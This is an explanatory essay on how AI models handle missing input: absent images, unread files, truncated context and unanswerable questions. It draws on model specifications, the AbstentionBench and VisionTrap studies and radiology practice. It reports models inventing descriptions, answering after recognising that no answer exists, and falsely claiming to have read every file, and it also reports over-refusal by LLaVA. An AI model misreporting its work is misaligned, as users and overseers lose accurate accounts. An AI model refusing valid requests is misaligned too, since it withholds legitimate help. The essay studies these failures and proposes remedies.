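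*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. Under the new version, a model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The new version also has several pages on the use of context, which covers memories, earlier conversations and material from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz summarizes part of the advice as working such information in "silently or naturally". That suits a preference for short answers, but if a remembered fact is wrong, a user who can't see that the answer relies on it has little chance of noticing the error.

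The previous version was more concrete. In it, OpenAI (2025) told models to say explicitly when they can't fulfil an instruction, then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in practice, so the rule probably still reflects what OpenAI wants. But the rule applies to instructions that a model can't carry out. A model told to "describe this mole" without a photograph can easily make up a description, so the rule helps only if the model treats the missing photograph as an obstacle.

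The values also leave open how much a model should disclose. A model that left some files unread can't truthfully say "I read every file", but truthfulness doesn't settle whether its brief has to list the unread ones. OpenAI's stated aim in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and these will include many decisions about flagging missing material.

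The Model Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully meet it. In OpenAI's compliance evaluations, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover the whole document, so they don't measure how often the models admit that something is missing.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional who is honest about what they did and didn't do and how confident they are, and who doesn't pretend that a weaker result is anything else. On long tasks, Anthropic suggests finding a way to ask a person a question, keeping choices clear and reversible, and continuing to work in the meantime. Anthropic doesn't specify a format for reporting missing input. It also allows Claude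 to decline a request without giving a reason, which may be sensible for a dangerous request but would be unhelpful for a missing file, because the user needs to know the reason.

Radiologists have a fixed place in the report for this information. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, summarizes the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine's standard, which requires the final report to include the indication, findings, impression and a comparison with prior studies. Documentation standards also call for recording any limitation of the examination. That list has no separate entry for a patient with no earlier study, but by custom many radiologists write "Comparison: none". Those two words are enough because other doctors know what they mean.

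A report generator is safer writing "none supplied" where a radiologist would write "none." The radiologist has normally searched the archive, whereas the generator has access only to what it received.

### Whether models notice the gap

These norms help only if a model recognizes that something is missing. The broadest test of this is AbstentionBench, the collection of questions on which GPT-5 did somewhat better than o3. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published it in 2025 with results for 20 models on 20 datasets. Some of its maths problems leave out a number that the answer depends on.

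Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, and they declined less even in maths and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. As with missing images, the models may never have trained on an unsolvable problem. A carefully written prompt helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not think it fixed the underlying weakness.

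The models they tested are now old, and a model can reason without becoming less candid. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, improved on o3 after OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities at a rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covers claims more like "I can open that link" than a description of a missing photograph, so it is only indirect evidence.

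A model can also recognize a gap without reporting it. In early trials for *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) saw models reason correctly that a question had no answer and then answer it confidently anyway. They therefore gave models a code to return if a question seemed unanswerable. They tested four models on 1,500 questions, such as what a mechanical horse eats, about images of impossible or fictional things. Each model answered once with four suggested answers and once without, and could return the code both times.

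| Model | Declined, with suggested answers | Declined, without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |

The ranges cover three kinds of image. Some answers here are reasonable, because a model can answer a question about Zeus within the myth. But the questions and images stayed the same, so the drop shows how strongly a list of options encourages models to answer, even when they are explicitly allowed not to.

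LLaVA declined 95% to 98% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 97% of 1,000 answerable ones when given no suggested answers, so it wasn't distinguishing between the two kinds.

### The case against flagging too much

A model that behaved like LLaVA would never mislead anyone about a missing image, but it wouldn't be useful. Even occasional false alarms make a model less useful, as when the retrained image models declined valid pictures. Needless questions are a nuisance too, and OpenAI tests for unnecessary requests for confirmation as a type of misbehaviour.

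A more serious worry is that people stop reading warnings. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Some of those decisions were right because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day may well dismiss an important one.

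Users will probably learn to ignore flags if too many are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests lack something important, and a model flags 45 of them. If it also flags 10% of the other 950, users see 140 flags, and only 32% are correct. If it flags 2% of the others, they see 64 flags, and 70% are correct. A standard disclaimer on every reply is the worst case, because it looks the same whether or not anything is missing.

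Readers respond to well-worded doubt, at least in the short term. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the engine less often and answered more accurately. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. The study tested general uncertainty in a single session, so it can't show how people would treat a specific flag about a missing file after seeing hundreds of them.

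The case against overuse is therefore a good argument for fewer and more specific flags, but a poor one for silence. A model can save the user time by leaving a gap unmentioned if it wouldn't change what the user does next. It can also state small assumptions in half a sentence and ask questions only about decisions that are hard to reverse. It can do all this without claiming to have seen something it didn't. Falsely saying "I read every file" misleads the user and saves no time.

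### What the software should report itself

A model can't report a gap it can't detect. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts old material from very long conversations, and that the user "may not be aware of this truncation". Unless the software leaves a marker, the model may not be able to detect the cut either. If the user then asks about "the budget I gave you earlier", the model may invent one. The program that made the cut can identify exactly what it removed, so it can notify both the user and the model.

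An agent also has less reason to guess when it can look up earlier material. In long sessions, Codex used to replace earlier work with a summary, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier messages and tool results, so it can check, for example, whether the tests passed yesterday.

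An app that counts attachments can tell the user at once that a photograph didn't arrive, and pass the count to the model. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, models invented images more often when they were told, falsely, that one was attached, so an accurate "attachments: 0" might well reduce this.

Search tools should distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, and return an error if it failed. For file reviews, the software can print the number of files opened, taken from the log, beside the agent's report. The reader of a security audit would then see "41 of 100 files opened" next to "I read the full service source".

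Output formats need a place for missing values too. Many developers feed a model's output into another program, which typically requires a precise format. If that format allows only a whole number, a model can report missing input only by breaking the format, which GPT-5.2 usually didn't do. A developer can avoid this conflict by adding a value that means "not received" and making the receiving program stop when it gets one. *VisionTrap* showed that models don't always use such a value when it is available, so software should fill it in directly whenever it can detect the missing input itself.

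The model has to use judgement to flag other gaps. A file count can't show whether the 59 unopened files matter to the user's question, and an attachment count can't show that a photograph is too blurred to reveal the edge of a mole.

In medicine, the flag also has to reach the person who signs the report. Under every framework that Elnaeem reviews, none of that person's responsibility passes to software. A warning shown only on the drafting screen may be gone by the time a doctor reads the report, so the report itself should include the words "no earlier study supplied".
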